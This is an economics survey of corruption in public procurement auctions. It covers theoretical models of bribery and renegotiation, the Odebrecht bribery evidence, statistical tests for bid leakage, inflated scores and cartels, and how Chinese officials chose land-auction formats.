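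Celentani and Ganuza show that competition does not always reduce corruption, although it is commonly thought to do so by leaving firms with less profit to share with officials. With more rivals in the example above, the firm might expect only 3 from an honest auction instead of 12. If the contract still pays 100, the official can now demand 37.

The price may also rise or fall. More firms make each unit of quality cheaper, which lowers the price, but the buyer responds by ordering more quality, which raises it. With the value and cost functions that Celentani and Ganuza chose, these two effects cancel. That leaves only the effect of the firm's weaker alternative, so corruption rises with the number of firms.

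The increase in corruption from adding firms can be small. Suppose an honest contract costs 1 on average and a unit of quality costs each firm between 1 and 2. Officials' personal costs of becoming corrupt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the minimal job and the expected penalties together cost 0.4. The formulas then imply that 27% of officials are corrupt with two firms and 29% with five, and that the share stays below 30% however many firms enter.

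The result reverses if the buyer cannot order more quality. If a standard job costs each firm anything from 0 to 1, going from two firms to five lowers the average price from 0.67 to 0.33, and the profit a firm expects from an honest auction from 0.17 to 0.03. The price falls by 0.2 more than the profit, so the most an official can demand falls by 0.2. Adding firms therefore reduces corruption when it mainly lowers the total price, and increases corruption when the buyer spends the savings on quality that only the official can check.

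Competition among firms can also increase corruption by making future contracts less profitable, which weakens the threat of banning a corrupt firm from them. Competition for the official's job can increase it too. If it produces inspectors who can check quality more cheaply, the buyer orders higher quality, and a false certificate becomes worth more. Even so, competition is not bad for the buyer, who gains from it whenever the official is honest.

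Wang finds the opposite in a similar model, where corruption becomes less likely as competition increases and more likely as the official gains power to misreport quality. The results may differ because Celentani and Ganuza's official can make any firm win, while an official who can exaggerate quality only to a limited extent will find it harder to make a chosen firm beat many rivals.

Wang also compares two kinds of scoring auction. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers what it offered. In a second-score auction, the bidder with the best score wins but need only match the second-best score. In the earlier bridge example, both kinds give the same result when the evaluator is honest.

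Wang finds that firms pay larger bribes in the second-score auction. This limits the earlier advice to prefer second-price auctions, which was based on revised bids being worthless in them. A false quality report is still valuable in a second-score auction, because a winner who skips a point of quality but has it certified anyway saves the full cost of that point.

### The best contract when an inspector can be bribed

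In Celentani and Ganuza's model, the buyer cannot discourage bribery by changing the rules, because the official has already decided whether to take bribes. In *Procurement Design with Corruption* (Burguet, 2014), the firm decides whether to bribe the inspector after signing the contract, so the contract's terms determine whether a bribe is profitable. The inspector will certify any quality for a fixed sum.

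Suppose a city again values each point of a bridge's quality at 1 million, but deals with only one firm. Supplying q points costs the firm q²/20 million, plus an extra cost per point that only the firm knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5 million. The city offers a menu of quality levels, each with a price to be added to that of a basic bridge. If the inspector is honest, the city does best with a menu under which it buys 10 points for 7.5 million from a firm with no extra cost, and fewer points the higher the extra cost, down to none at 0.5 million. The city gains 1.67 million on average.

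If the inspector takes bribes of 3 million, a firm can build the basic bridge, claim 10 points, pay the bribe and make 4.5 million. Even the most efficient firm makes only 2.5 million honestly, so every firm would bribe, and the city would pay 7.5 million for points it didn't get. The least efficient firm makes no profit honestly, so it would bribe if any price on the menu were above 3 million. To prevent bribery, the city must keep every price at or below 3 million.

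The highest price must cover the cost of the highest quality. It must also leave the most efficient firm as much profit as it could make by posing as a less efficient one, and that profit grows with the quality the city buys from less efficient firms. The city can therefore lower the highest price by buying lower quality from either the most efficient firm or the less efficient ones.

It makes sense to cut quality for inefficient firms because quality is expensive for them to supply. The most efficient firms supply it most cheaply, but the tenth point is still worth no more to the city than it costs the best firm. The city therefore loses almost nothing by giving up a little quality from the most efficient firms, and this leaves room under the 3 million limit to buy from firms it would otherwise have to turn away.

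In Burguet's solution, the city sets a minimum and a maximum quality and does not change what it buys from the firms in between. In this example, it would buy between 1.7 and 4.9 points, for an average gain of 1.44 million. Buying quality from the middle firms also raises the highest price, so the city can do slightly better by buying less from them. Under its best menu, the city sets a maximum of 5.1 points and buys 0.8 points less from every firm below the maximum, so the least efficient 8% supply none. The average gain is then 1.45 million. Burguet's main conclusion, that quality falls at both ends, still holds.

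Firms pay no bribes under this menu, so an audit would find nothing wrong. The city still loses 0.22 million on average because it now orders lower quality.

The best contract does not always eliminate bribery. If the firm learns the size of the bribe only after signing, the inspector may turn out to accept a very small one, and ruling out every bribe would mean buying almost no quality. The buyer then tolerates some bribery and orders less from every firm. The same happens where small favours cost little and people tolerate them.

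### Bidding low and renegotiating

A buyer can choose between firms before it awards a contract, but once the winner has done part of the work, the buyer depends on that firm. The economist Oliver Williamson called this the fundamental transformation. At the bid opening, an official can raise the winner's price only as far as the runner-up's bid, but no rival bid limits the price in a renegotiation.

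*Renegotiations and Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2019) models firms that expect this. Suppose a road is worth 150 to the public, and two firms can each build it for 100. After the award, the winner and the government bargain over the difference between the road's value and the winning bid. The firm gets 20% of that difference without a bribe. If it bribes the official, it gets 50%, the official gets 4% and the public keeps the rest.

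Competition drives expected profits to zero, so a firm bids low enough to offset what it expects to gain later. With bribery, the bid b must satisfy b − 100 + 0.5(150 − b) = 0, which gives b = 50. Without bribes, the same calculation with 0.2 instead of 0.5 gives b = 87.5.

| | No bribes | Both firms bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | 87.5 | 50 |
| Added in renegotiation | 12.5 | 54 |
| Buyer pays in total | 100 | 104 |
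| Official receives | 0 | 4 |
| Winner's profit | 0 | 0 |
| Growth in the contract's price | 14% | 108% |

The price more than doubles under bribery, but the buyer loses only 4, the amount of the bribe. The overrun is much larger than the loss because the firms have already given most of the overrun back by bidding lower. As with the price cut at the bid opening, the buyer's loss is a transfer when the firms are alike and equally willing to bribe.

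Waste arises when some firms are willing to bribe and others are not. Suppose a third firm could build the road for 80 but refuses to bribe. It would bid 62.5 and lose to a bid of 50, so the road would cost 20 more to build than necessary. An honest firm could win only if its cost were below 70. Campos and colleagues suggest that this may be why American firms, which US law forbids from bribing abroad, rarely take part in large Latin American projects. In *The company you keep*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic make a related argument about lobbying. They argue that countries that readily renegotiate contracts attract firms that are good at renegotiating and less good at building.

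This route to corruption also makes it less clear whether competition helps. In *Renegotiation, Corruption and Cost Overruns in Procurement* (Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum, 2023), only one firm can bribe, and the promise of favourable treatment lets it bid lower. Suppose the favour is worth 2 in the bidding. It raises the firm's expected profit by 1.1 if the firm's cost could be up to 10 above or below its rivals', and by 1.5 if the difference is at most 2, because a small advantage is then more likely to decide the auction. Industries in which firms have similar costs and low profits are therefore more exposed to this kind of corruption.

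In the 2025 version of their paper, Arozamena and colleagues find that corruption is more likely when the corrupt firm faces fewer competitors and when the contract leaves more to renegotiate. The second finding gives a buyer who fears corruption a reason to spend more on specifying the work in advance.

### What Odebrecht paid for

For a long time the evidence was indirect. Guasch and Straub (2009), in *Corruption and concession renegotiations*, examined more than 300 water and transport concessions that Latin American governments awarded between 1989 and 2000. In more corrupt countries, firms started more renegotiations and governments started fewer. We would expect this pattern if firms can bribe officials to grant better terms and to refrain from seeking changes themselves. But the study measured corruption by country, so it could not show which contracts involved bribes.

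In 2016 the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht admitted paying $788 million in bribes in twelve countries and agreed to a fine of $2.6 billion. Its executives described what the company got in return. *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2021) combined their confessions with court records, government documents and press reports on 88 projects in eight Latin American countries, and found evidence of bribes in 62 of them.

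| | Projects with bribes | Projects without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 62 | 26 |
| Cost growth, weighted by project size | 70.8% | 5.6% |
| Cost growth, simple average | 59.1% | 16.3% |
| Bribes as a share of final cost | 0.79% | – |
| Profit from bribes as a share of final cost | 1.95% | – |

The weighted gap depends heavily on one country. The 88 projects exceeded their initial estimates by about $16 billion in total, and more than half of that came from six projects in Argentina, whose combined cost tripled. In a separate analysis of Brazil, costs grew by 18.9% on projects with bribes and 4.1% on those without. Odebrecht may have chosen to bribe on the projects with the most to renegotiate, so the bribes may not have caused the whole difference.

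On a road project in Callao, Peru, Odebrecht paid the regional governor $4 million and asked him to raise the official reference price, which limited how much it could bid. According to an Odebrecht executive, the governor said the finance ministry would not agree, but promised to make up the difference in a renegotiation. Officials later renegotiated the contract eight times, and its cost rose from $106 million to $161 million.

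Campos and colleagues found that Odebrecht paid bribes to bias the tender in 46 projects and to get better terms in a renegotiation in 30. In 9, it paid because an official had threatened to block the project. Some projects involved more than one of these reasons.

### Why the bribes were small

Bribes of less than 1% were small compared with cost growth of 70%. One possible explanation, from the model of low bids, is that competition had already used up most of the gain from renegotiating, leaving little for officials or shareholders. Odebrecht's profits between 2004 and 2014 were only about 1% of its revenue.

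The model also explains how the company could grow so fast without becoming more profitable. In 2006 Odebrecht set up the Division of Structured Operations, which paid bribes through shell companies and offshore accounts. Other firms mostly paid in cash, some of which disappeared on the way, and the officials had to hide the rest. Campos and colleagues estimate that a $3 million bribe from Odebrecht could achieve as much as a $10 million bribe from a competitor.

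In the road example, that would let Odebrecht pay 1.2 where its rival pays 4, and still win with building costs up to about 1.5 higher than its rival's. If every firm's cost is between 99.5 and 100.5, Odebrecht wins every contract but makes an average profit of only about 1.5. Its actual construction sales rose from about $2 billion in 2003 to $17 billion in 2016. The match with the model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose assumptions to fit the low profits and large renegotiations.

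Campos and colleagues also point out that no single official controlled a whole project, and that large bribes are easier to detect. For example, Odebrecht agreed to pay President Alejandro Toledo up to $35 million for his help with Peru's Southern Interoceanic Highway, according to its executives. But the agency running the tender refused to raise the reference price, and Toledo received only $20 million. Eight renegotiations then raised the highway's cost from $263 million to $654 million.

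The low-bid explanation requires real competition, but in three quarters of the bribed projects Odebrecht had paid to weaken it. On Colombia's Ruta del Sol highway, it paid a vice-minister $6.5 million for entry requirements that its rivals then failed to meet. Expecting to be the only bidder, it bid close to the maximum. *The Price of Corruption* (Chávez Padilla, 2026) found that in Peru, firms that had colluded bid near the ceiling, while competitive winners gave the state a discount of about 10%. A firm that has removed its rivals has no reason to pass the gains from renegotiation back to the state through a low bid, so the overrun may be much closer to the public's true loss.

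If that was common, Odebrecht's profits should have been larger, unless the money left the company unrecorded. To check for this, Campos and colleagues looked at the owning family's wealth, which Forbes put at $4 billion to $6 billion, and at the fine, which the American authorities reduced because a larger one would have bankrupted the company. Both are consistent with low profits, but neither rules out hidden ones.

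### Telling a bribe from a surprise

Many renegotiations are honest, as when engineers find unexpected rock or a town needs an exit that the designers forgot. Campos and colleagues cite a study of 819 Californian highway contracts in which the final price averaged 5.8% above the original. That is close to the 5.6% increase on Odebrecht's projects without bribes, so an overrun of that size is not a sign of corruption.

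A larger overrun does not prove corruption either. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2005), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, distinguish contract changes that benefit both sides from those that only shift money from one to the other, and a government may want the second kind without any bribe. *Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships*, which covers 610 highway partnerships in Colombia, Chile and Peru, supports another explanation, that accounting rules let governments use these contracts to spend money without the legislative approval they would normally need.

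The kind of change made to a contract can be better evidence of corruption than the size of the change, because a genuine surprise would affect the work the firm had already agreed to do. After Odebrecht won the Ruta del Sol highway contract, it paid $4.6 million to an intermediary, and officials added a separate road to the contract without a tender. Colombia's comptroller had advised that a contract for a highway between two points could not be extended to a third.

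Chávez Padilla finds that Peruvian concessions went over budget by more than half when firms had paid bribes, and by less than a fifth otherwise. As with Odebrecht, firms may have bribed on the projects that were easiest to inflate, so the bribes probably added no more than this difference.

Buyers can act against corrupt renegotiation without knowing which contract changes are corrupt. In 2010 Chile began to require that independent experts review renegotiations of public-private partnerships and that extra work go to open tender, with the original winner excluded. *Infrastructure and Corruption* (Engel, 2023) reports that renegotiations during construction came to 26.1% of investment on highways under the old law and 0.7% under the new one. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

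Reviewers can be bribed too. According to Peruvian prosecutors, Odebrecht paid two members of an arbitration panel to approve $28.3 million in extra spending on another highway. Barring the original winner from extra work relies less on honesty, because it removes what a bribe would buy. In the road example, firms that expected to gain nothing from renegotiation would bid their costs, and the honest firm that could build the road for 80 would win.

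## 2005 to 2026: finding corrupt auctions in bidding records

Odebrecht's bribes came to light because its executives confessed. When nobody confesses, economists have to look for signs of corruption in the bids. Each scheme leaves a different pattern in the records, but any of these patterns can also have an innocent cause.

| Scheme | Sign in the records | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
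| Winner's price moved to just below the runner-up's | Top two bids unusually close | Firms with similar costs |
| Favourite sees leaked bids | Last bid wins, narrowly, near the deadline | Strong firms wait because they fear a leak |
| Evaluator inflates a quality score | Winners seem too efficient | The winners really are better |
| Official tailors the criteria | Few bidders and huge gaps in the scores | A specialised job with one good supplier |
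| Cartel submits fake losing bids | The same firms keep losing to the same winners | A lasting cost advantage |

When a corrupt auctioneer rigs the price for a favoured bidder, the gap between the two best bids narrows, whereas a cartel tends to widen it because its losing members bid well above the chosen winner to avoid getting the contract by accident. Searching for "strange" bids is therefore of little use unless investigators have a particular scheme in mind. Renegotiation may leave no sign in the bids except a low winning price, so investigators have to look at later changes to the contract.

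### Winning bids that are too close

In 2005 Ingraham published a test for corruption based on New York's school-construction auctions, a market worth about $1 billion a year, where a worker had read out false bids for contractors who paid. *Detecting Quality Manipulation Corruption in Scoring Auctions* (Huang, 2015) explains that the test looks for an unusually small gap between the two lowest bids, which is a trace of magic number cheating. If four firms have costs anywhere from 60 to 100, the two lowest honest bids differ by 6 on average, while a rigged winning bid might be only 1 below the next lowest.

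Ingraham knew that certain auctions were rigged, which was a rare advantage. He compared them with all the others and found that the cheating had significantly distorted the bids. He also compared individual auctioneers' auctions from before and after news of the scandal broke, and found differences for two auctioneers, only one of whom had been charged with rigging bids.

Those two differences were significant at the 10% level, which is a weak standard. A test at that level would flag one innocent auctioneer in ten even if nothing had changed. The scandal may also have changed how honest firms bid. The result is a good reason to investigate the second auctioneer but not strong evidence of guilt.

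### Favourites who bid last

Russian public bodies make small purchases, such as food for a school kitchen, through sealed-bid auctions that stay open for at least a week. The official website records the time of every bid, which sealed-bid records rarely include.

These times matter because of bid leakage, in which the auctioneer passes rivals' sealed bids to a favoured firm. The favoured firm has to bid last to see every other bid, and as late as possible so that nobody bids after it. When it wins, it wins by a small margin, as the New York contractors did.

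Korovkin (2018), in *Essays on Firms and Institutions*, describes a test from joint work with Pasha Andreyanov and Alec Davidson, which they applied to 4.3 million auctions held between 2011 and 2016. They assume that in an honest auction, the time of a bid is unrelated to its size. With three bidders, the last one should win a third of the time, but last bidders won 39.7% of the time and the others won 30.1% each.

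The difference between these figures gives the share of corrupt auctions. Suppose a share a of the auctions is corrupt and the last bidder wins all of those, while each of the three firms is equally likely to win the rest. The last bidder then wins with probability a + (1 − a)/3, and each of the others with probability (1 − a)/3. The difference is a, which here is 9.6%. Across all testable auctions, the estimate is 10.8%.

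Scaled up to the whole period, that comes to over 380,000 contracts worth about $1.2 billion, which is the value of the contracts, not the money lost. Korovkin estimates that cutting the corrupt share from its average of about 10% to zero would lower prices by 3%, if the link between corruption and prices is causal.

The 3% is the net result of two effects that Korovkin found. A leak raises the price when the favourite wins, but it also makes honest firms bid lower, as Arozamena and Weinschelbaum's theory predicts for most distributions. The first effect was larger overall, but among the auctioneers and firms that appeared most often, prices were lowest with some corruption rather than none.

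### When honest firms wait too

The estimate assumes that honest firms' timing is unrelated to the size of their bids. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019) argue in *Identifying Bid Leakage In Procurement Auctions* that this assumption fails wherever firms suspect a leak. An honest firm can protect itself by bidding late, when there is little time to pass its bid on to a rival, but waiting takes effort and risks missing the deadline. Some Russian firms reportedly delivered their bids in person just before the deadline.

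The firms with the lowest costs have the most reason to bid late. Suppose three firms each have a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer will pay at most 1. In an honest auction, a firm with a cost of 0 expects a profit of 1/3, and a firm with a cost of 0.5 expects only 1/24. The first firm has eight times as much profit to lose from a leak, so it waits longer to bid. It also bids lower, so late bids would win more often even if no auctioneer ever leaked anything.

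Ivanov and Nesterov used data from 1.4 million Russian auctions held between 2014 and 2018. They treated the runners-up as honest and the winners as a mixture of honest and corrupt firms. They trained a machine-learning program to tell winners from runners-up using a few facts about each bid, such as whether it was the last one submitted, how close to the deadline it was, how far it was below the next bid, and whether the firm had dealt with the auctioneer before. A winning bid is more suspicious the more it differs from a typical runner-up's.

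Some of the difference could have innocent causes, so Ivanov and Nesterov built a comparison set by deleting the winner of every auction. They then treated the runner-up as the winner and the third-placed firm as the runner-up. Neither firm won through a leak, so any difference between them should have innocent causes. Ivanov and Nesterov subtracted this difference from the one in the real auctions and attributed the rest to leaks.

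Ivanov and Nesterov first estimated that 16% of auctions were affected. Their revised version, *Stealed-bid Auctions* (2019), lowered this to about 9% for auctions with three or more bidders and 10% to 11% for those with two. The program identified 53.8% of real winners and runners-up correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It identified 50.9% correctly in the comparison set, so timing is slightly informative even among losers, and the assumption behind Korovkin's test does not quite hold.

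Korovkin and his co-authors had checked the assumption by leaving out winning bids that came last, and found that the remaining late bids were not lower than early ones. Ivanov and Nesterov reproduced this, but when they left out all winning bids, later bids did tend to be lower. The original check was probably biased towards its result, because it removed the lowest late bids but kept the lowest early ones.

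The revised method assumes that, without leaks, the difference between first and second place would be the same as between second and third. This is not exactly true either, but it fits the data far better than the original assumption. When Ivanov and Nesterov applied their method to the comparison set as if it were real, it found leaks in only 0.2% of auctions. Both teams still estimate that leaks occurred in roughly one auction in ten.

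Their cost estimates differ more. Ivanov and Nesterov estimate that leaks added about 500 million roubles, or 1.5%, to the total price of the contracts, half of Korovkin's 3%. The discount from the buyer's ceiling price was about 10 percentage points smaller in corrupt auctions than in honest ones.

Estimating how common leaks are is much easier than finding them. Only about 1.5% of the auctions had an estimated probability of corruption above one half, so most of the estimated leaks are spread over auctions that were each more likely honest than not, which gives a prosecutor little to act on. The estimated chance of a leak rises as the winning margin shrinks, but falls again when the margin is below 0.2% of the ceiling price, perhaps because favourites avoid winning so narrowly that it looks suspicious.

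A cartel can also produce late winners, if its chosen winner bids last so that no other member can undercut it. Ivanov and Nesterov reply that such a firm would not need to wait until just before the deadline, or to know the auctioneer. But their data contain signs of collusion. In 5% of auctions with two bidders, both firms bid exactly the ceiling price. The earlier bid wins a tie, which partly explains why the last bidder won slightly less than half of all two-bidder auctions.

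Korovkin's thesis also tests for cartels by looking for firms that submit their bids at the same time. Between 8% and 23% of winners and runners-up did so. Their prices were 8% to 9% higher, and their bids were up to 50% closer together. Two close bids can therefore be a sign of collusion between the firms or of a leak.

### Auctions with one bidder

Nearly half of the Russian auctions had a single bidder, so there was no runner-up to compare with the winner. Researchers and the European Commission often use the share of such auctions as a measure of corruption, although a remote town may have only one supplier.

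In *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021), Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski tried to separate honest single-bidder auctions from corrupt ones. They treated auctions with several bidders as honest and estimated that at most 46% of single-bidder auctions resembled them, leaving at least 54% as suspicious.

About a quarter of the bids in single-bidder auctions stood out strongly, and nearly all of those were exactly at the ceiling price. Some came from firms that had never dealt with the buyer, or had existed briefly and bid fewer than five times, which fits a company set up to take a contract and then disappear. Others came from established firms outside the Moscow region that had dealt with the buyer before. These firms could be corrupt, or they could be local monopolists with no reason to bid lower.

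The starting assumption is also doubtful. A corrupt buyer could register several companies and have them all bid, and the method would count that auction as honest.

### Scores that are too high or too far apart

In a scoring auction, a bribed evaluator leaves a different pattern. In Huang's model, the false points the evaluator awards let the favoured firm make a better offer than its real efficiency would allow, while its rivals bid as usual.

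Inflated marks can't be detected from a single auction, because they make a weak firm look just like a strong one. Huang's tests therefore compare winners with losers over many auctions. Suppose three firms bid in each auction, and each firm's strength, meaning the best score it could offer without making a loss, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. From weakest to strongest, the firms' strengths should average 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the losers in the data average 0.25 and 0.5 but the winners average 0.9, somebody may be inflating the winners' marks.

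Huang used these tests and found that bids in Chinese server-room tenders generally fit honest competition. An earlier version of Huang's paper, from 2015, reported some signs of corruption where quality had a high weight or the estimated cost was large. Huang argues that this kind of test is useful even if corrupt officials know about it, since they can avoid detection only by telling smaller lies.

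Chen, who studied tailored criteria, used data on more than 300,000 purchases in one Chinese province between 2006 and 2021. Chinese law requires at least three qualified bidders. Exactly three bidders took part in 61% of the auctions, and four in 18%. In comparable American data, the number of bidders is spread smoothly, and over a fifth of auctions have more than seven. In the Chinese auctions with three bidders, the winner usually scored far higher than the others.

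In one of these auctions, in 2013, a county bought organic fertiliser on a budget of about 5 million yuan. The three firms bid nearly the same price, but their total scores were 98.3, 51.2 and 46.7. The winner got 68.4 of the 70 quality points, and its rivals got 21.2 and 17.2. The official in charge later confessed to manipulating the scoring rules and received a seven-year prison sentence. The winner admitted promising a kickback of 5%.

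Such gaps are suspicious because competitive firms do not give up profit by offering more than they need to. In the example with strengths between 0 and 1, a firm with a strength of 0.9 and two rivals offers a score of 0.6, which is what it expects the better rival to be able to manage. Chen estimated how strong the losers should have been in each auction, given the winning score, and tested whether they were weaker. In the fertiliser auction, the losers should have averaged about 91 but averaged about 54.

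By this test, about 65% of all the auctions were suspicious, or 57% after correcting for the number of tests. The share was 70% with three bidders and 51% with four. Huang's finding of honest competition doesn't contradict this, because losers compete as usual when marks are inflated, whereas tailored criteria drive serious rivals away and leave firms that bid only so that there are enough bidders.

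### How often the alarm is false

Most tests of this kind have no list of proven cases to check against. As a substitute, Chen had five procurement experts read the tender documents for 500 randomly chosen projects. Without knowing who had bid or won, the experts marked any criteria that seemed designed for a particular firm. In a tender for security cameras, for example, only one manufacturer could supply the test reports the buyer asked for.

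The experts and the test agreed on 82% of the projects. The experts had found suspicious criteria in 91% of the projects the test flagged, but they found such criteria in 375 of all 500 projects, so flagging projects at random would have been right 75% of the time.

The test flagged 85% of the projects that the experts considered tailored and 26% of those they considered clean. Its value depends heavily on how common corruption is. If 9% of auctions were corrupt, as Ivanov and Nesterov estimate for leaks in Russia, then out of 1,000 auctions the test would flag about 76 corrupt ones and 233 honest ones, so three quarters of its alarms would be false.

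The experts' judgement does not prove bribery either, since an official might copy a favourite supplier's specifications out of laziness. Chen's patterns could also arise because an honest official with two good candidates recruits a weak third to meet a legal minimum of three bidders, or because one firm is much better than its rivals. The losers might instead belong to an ordinary cartel, but Chen considers this unlikely because 86% of the pairs of firms that bid together did so no more than twice.

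Anti-corruption investigations provide some support for the test. After the authorities investigated an official, the share of suspicious auctions in that official's department fell by about 6 percentage points within three quarters, although the effect did not last.

Chen also estimated the effects of removing the tailoring. If the pre-chosen winners had to compete without special criteria, they would cut their prices by 12% and raise quality by 4%. With two additional bidders, prices would fall by 14.5%, and the average score, which Chen uses as a measure of welfare, would rise by 9.6%. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 11%. The additional bidders account for about 30% of the gain, and their number is a rough guess that Chen derived from the effect of the investigations.

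### Firms that always lose

A cartel often needs some members to submit cover bids, which are meant to lose, so that the auction looks competitive. Corrupt officials may also need cover bids, as in China, where an auction with only two bidders is not valid.

A firm may keep winning the same kind of contract because its costs are lower, and this looks like a cartel dividing up the market. *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019) uses near-ties to tell the two apart. When two honest firms bid almost the same amount, luck decides which one wins, so over many near-ties the winners and losers should be alike. If the firm that held the previous contract wins most of them, lower costs are not a good explanation. A favourite who sees the other bids would also win most near-ties, so this test may catch leaks as well as cartels.

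Another approach uses auctions with several rounds, such as those in Japan, where firms bid again if every bid exceeds a secret ceiling. In a cartel, the same firm tends to stay lowest in every round, even when its lead is tiny. Korovkin cites an estimate, based on this kind of evidence, that colluding firms won about 7,600 construction contracts worth $8.6 billion, or 19% of the national government's projects.

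A change in the rules can also expose a cartel. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids fell significantly when Japan's infrastructure ministry began to score bids subjectively, and that competition could not explain the drop. They argue that subjective scores make a cartel harder to police, presumably because its members can no longer tell whether a firm won by cheating or because an evaluator liked its proposal. This complicates the advice to be wary of quality scores, which can also hurt a cartel that has no official on its side.

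All these methods require the losing bids, which many public records leave out. In *Recurrent losers* (November 2026), Villamil and Kertész use only the names of the bidders and the winner. They studied 200,065 contracts for roads, flood defences and other works that Philippine district offices awarded between 2017 and 2025.

Villamil and Kertész treated each office in each three-year term of Congress as a market. For every pair of firms that met at least three times in the same market, they asked whether one of them won unusually often when the other also bid. Suppose two firms meet in eight auctions with four bidders each, and one of them wins six. If every bidder had an equal chance, that firm would win two on average, and six or more only about 0.4% of the time. After allowing for the large number of comparisons, they found 8,728 cases of one firm winning unusually often when another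 also bid, in 407 of 564 markets.

They then ranked the 188 offices by the share of contested auctions in which such a pair took part. Two of the three offices that investigators have referred to the competition authority for bid rigging were among the top 12 in 2023 to 2025. A random ranking would place at least two of the three that high only about 1% of the time. But this check covers just three offices, and the records end as an investigation into flood-control projects was causing awards to fall.

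The method's weak point is its assumption that every bidder has an equal chance of winning. A firm with low costs that honestly wins half of its four-bidder auctions would eventually seem to have a suspicious relationship with each of its regular rivals. Villamil and Kertész accept that their method cannot prove collusion, and suggest using it to choose which markets to investigate, then examining the bids, the firms' owners and the officials' decisions. In the Philippines, ownership may matter most, since Senate hearings in 2025 examined companies that shared owners and had bid against each other.

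## 2013 to 2026: what favouritism costs when officials choose the rules or the bidders

An official can favour a firm by choosing the kind of sale or the list of bidders, without leaking bids or inflating the firm's score. The law often allows these choices, which makes favouritism hard to prove. To measure its cost, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it. This is difficult because a firm with connections to officials may win on merit, and an official may choose a looser procedure because the purchase is awkward.

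### Choosing the format: land in Chinese cities

Chinese cities sell multi-decade rights to use urban land. In the 1990s officials negotiated most of these sales in private, often for a tiny fraction of the market value. A 2002 law replaced negotiation with public auctions, but let city land bureaus choose between two main formats. One is an ascending auction, also called an English auction. The other is a two-stage auction, or listing, in which developers post bids for ten working days and an English auction follows only if more than one of them is still competing.

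According to Cai, Henderson and Zhang (2013), in *China's land market auctions*, a favoured developer can use the first stage of an auction to signal that the land is taken. The land bureau can keep the opening date vague and delay approving other bidders, so that only the favourite can bid when the auction opens. The favourite bids exactly the reserve price, the lowest the city will accept. Other developers then stay out because they expect the bureau to help the favourite later, for example by allowing a bigger building than the rules permit.

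Suppose the reserve price is 100 and entering the auction costs 5. An honest developer values the plot at 130. The favourite values it at 110, or 150 with the bureau's help. If the honest developer sees the signal, she stays out and the favourite pays 100. In an English auction she gets no warning. If she thinks there is an even chance that nobody else will bid, she expects to gain 15, which exceeds the entry cost, so she enters and pushes the price up to 130. The favourite wins either way, but pays the city 30 less in the format that allows a signal.

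A draft of the paper, *China's Land Market Auctions* (Cai, Henderson and Zhang, 2010), covers 2,302 auctions in 15 cities between 2003 and 2007, of which 72% were two-stage. Plots sold in two-stage auctions fetched about 17% less than other plots with similar reserve prices, sizes and locations. The reserve price is a useful measure of a plot's quality because a committee sets it from an independent appraisal before the bureau picks the auction format.

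The plots could still differ in ways the data do not show, so Cai and colleagues looked for times when officials had a reason to appear clean. In the month before a new party secretary took over a city, the land bureau held more English auctions than usual, and a month later it held fewer. The number of auctions and the reserve prices did not follow this pattern. Bureaus also switched briefly to English auctions around land-corruption cases.

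Cai and colleagues used these switches to estimate the effect of the format and found a larger gap, 0.70 in natural logarithms, which means a two-stage auction roughly halves the price. The larger gap implies that officials were selling the better land through the more corruptible format, although they said in surveys that they used it for land few people wanted.

This evidence rests on only 17 changes of party secretary and 27 corruption cases, and Cai and colleagues worked out when the cases took effect by experimenting with the data. However, the estimate is almost the same with only the changes of party secretary.

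Cai and colleagues put more trust in a model in which the price cannot fall below the reserve. In this model, a two-stage auction lowers the chance of competition by 43 percentage points, but the format does not affect the price once two or more developers compete. They estimate that English auctions would have raised 300 billion yuan from the land sold in two-stage auctions, instead of 228 billion, a gain of 32%. The estimate leaves out how developers would react if all land became more expensive. *A choice of auction type allows for corruption to persist*, a summary of the published paper from Microeconomic Insights, adds that value is also lost if the officials' partners are not the most efficient developers.

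Li (2019), in *Information and Corruption*, disputes the claim about the better land. Li agrees that two-stage auctions are more open to corruption when the seller knows more than the bidders, but concludes that local governments tend to use them for low-value land. If so, worse plots would explain part of the raw price gap.

### What happens when officials are afraid

Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which began in late 2012, provides another test. Teams of inspectors visited one group of provinces after another, and thousands of officials were investigated. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (Manso, 2026) combines records of these cases with 209,706 sales of residential land in 346 prefectures (city regions) between 2010 and 2017.

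Indictments are not random. Inspectors may go to richer places first, and their visits may then change the local economy. Manso estimated each prefecture's chance of an indictment in each month from its past indictments, economy, population and fixed characteristics, then gave more weight to months with unlikely outcomes. If the estimates are right, this weighting removes the link between indictments and those factors, much as a random experiment would.

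In a month with an indictment, the chance that a prefecture sold any land by listing fell by 1.16 percentage points, from about 89%. It also fell in the month before and in each of the next three months, and the five declines add up to 7.78 points, or one extra month without a listing for every 13 prefectures. The measure is coarse, since a prefecture that moves four of its five listings to English auctions still counts as selling by listing. The result depends on comparing each prefecture with itself over time. When Manso allowed only for differences between provinces, the effect was half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

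The average price of land rose by 6.8% in months with an indictment. The change in format is probably too small to explain the whole rise. Officials may also have given smaller favours or sold less land. Manso cites a study that found land supply fell sharply after a city's leaders were indicted.

The effect on listings did not last. The total number of months in which a prefecture had seen indictments made no difference, which suggests that officials went back to listings once the danger had passed. Manso offers two explanations, both of which fit the data. Corrupt officials may have paused and then resumed, or honest ones may have avoided a format that looked corrupt while inspectors were around. If the second is right, some of the listings the campaign stopped were harmless.

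### Choosing how many firms to invite

A procurement official may choose the bidders instead of the format. *Equilibrium Competition, Social Welfare and Corruption in Procurement Auctions* (Li and Xu, 2017) models an official who decides how many firms to invite and takes a bribe from the winner.

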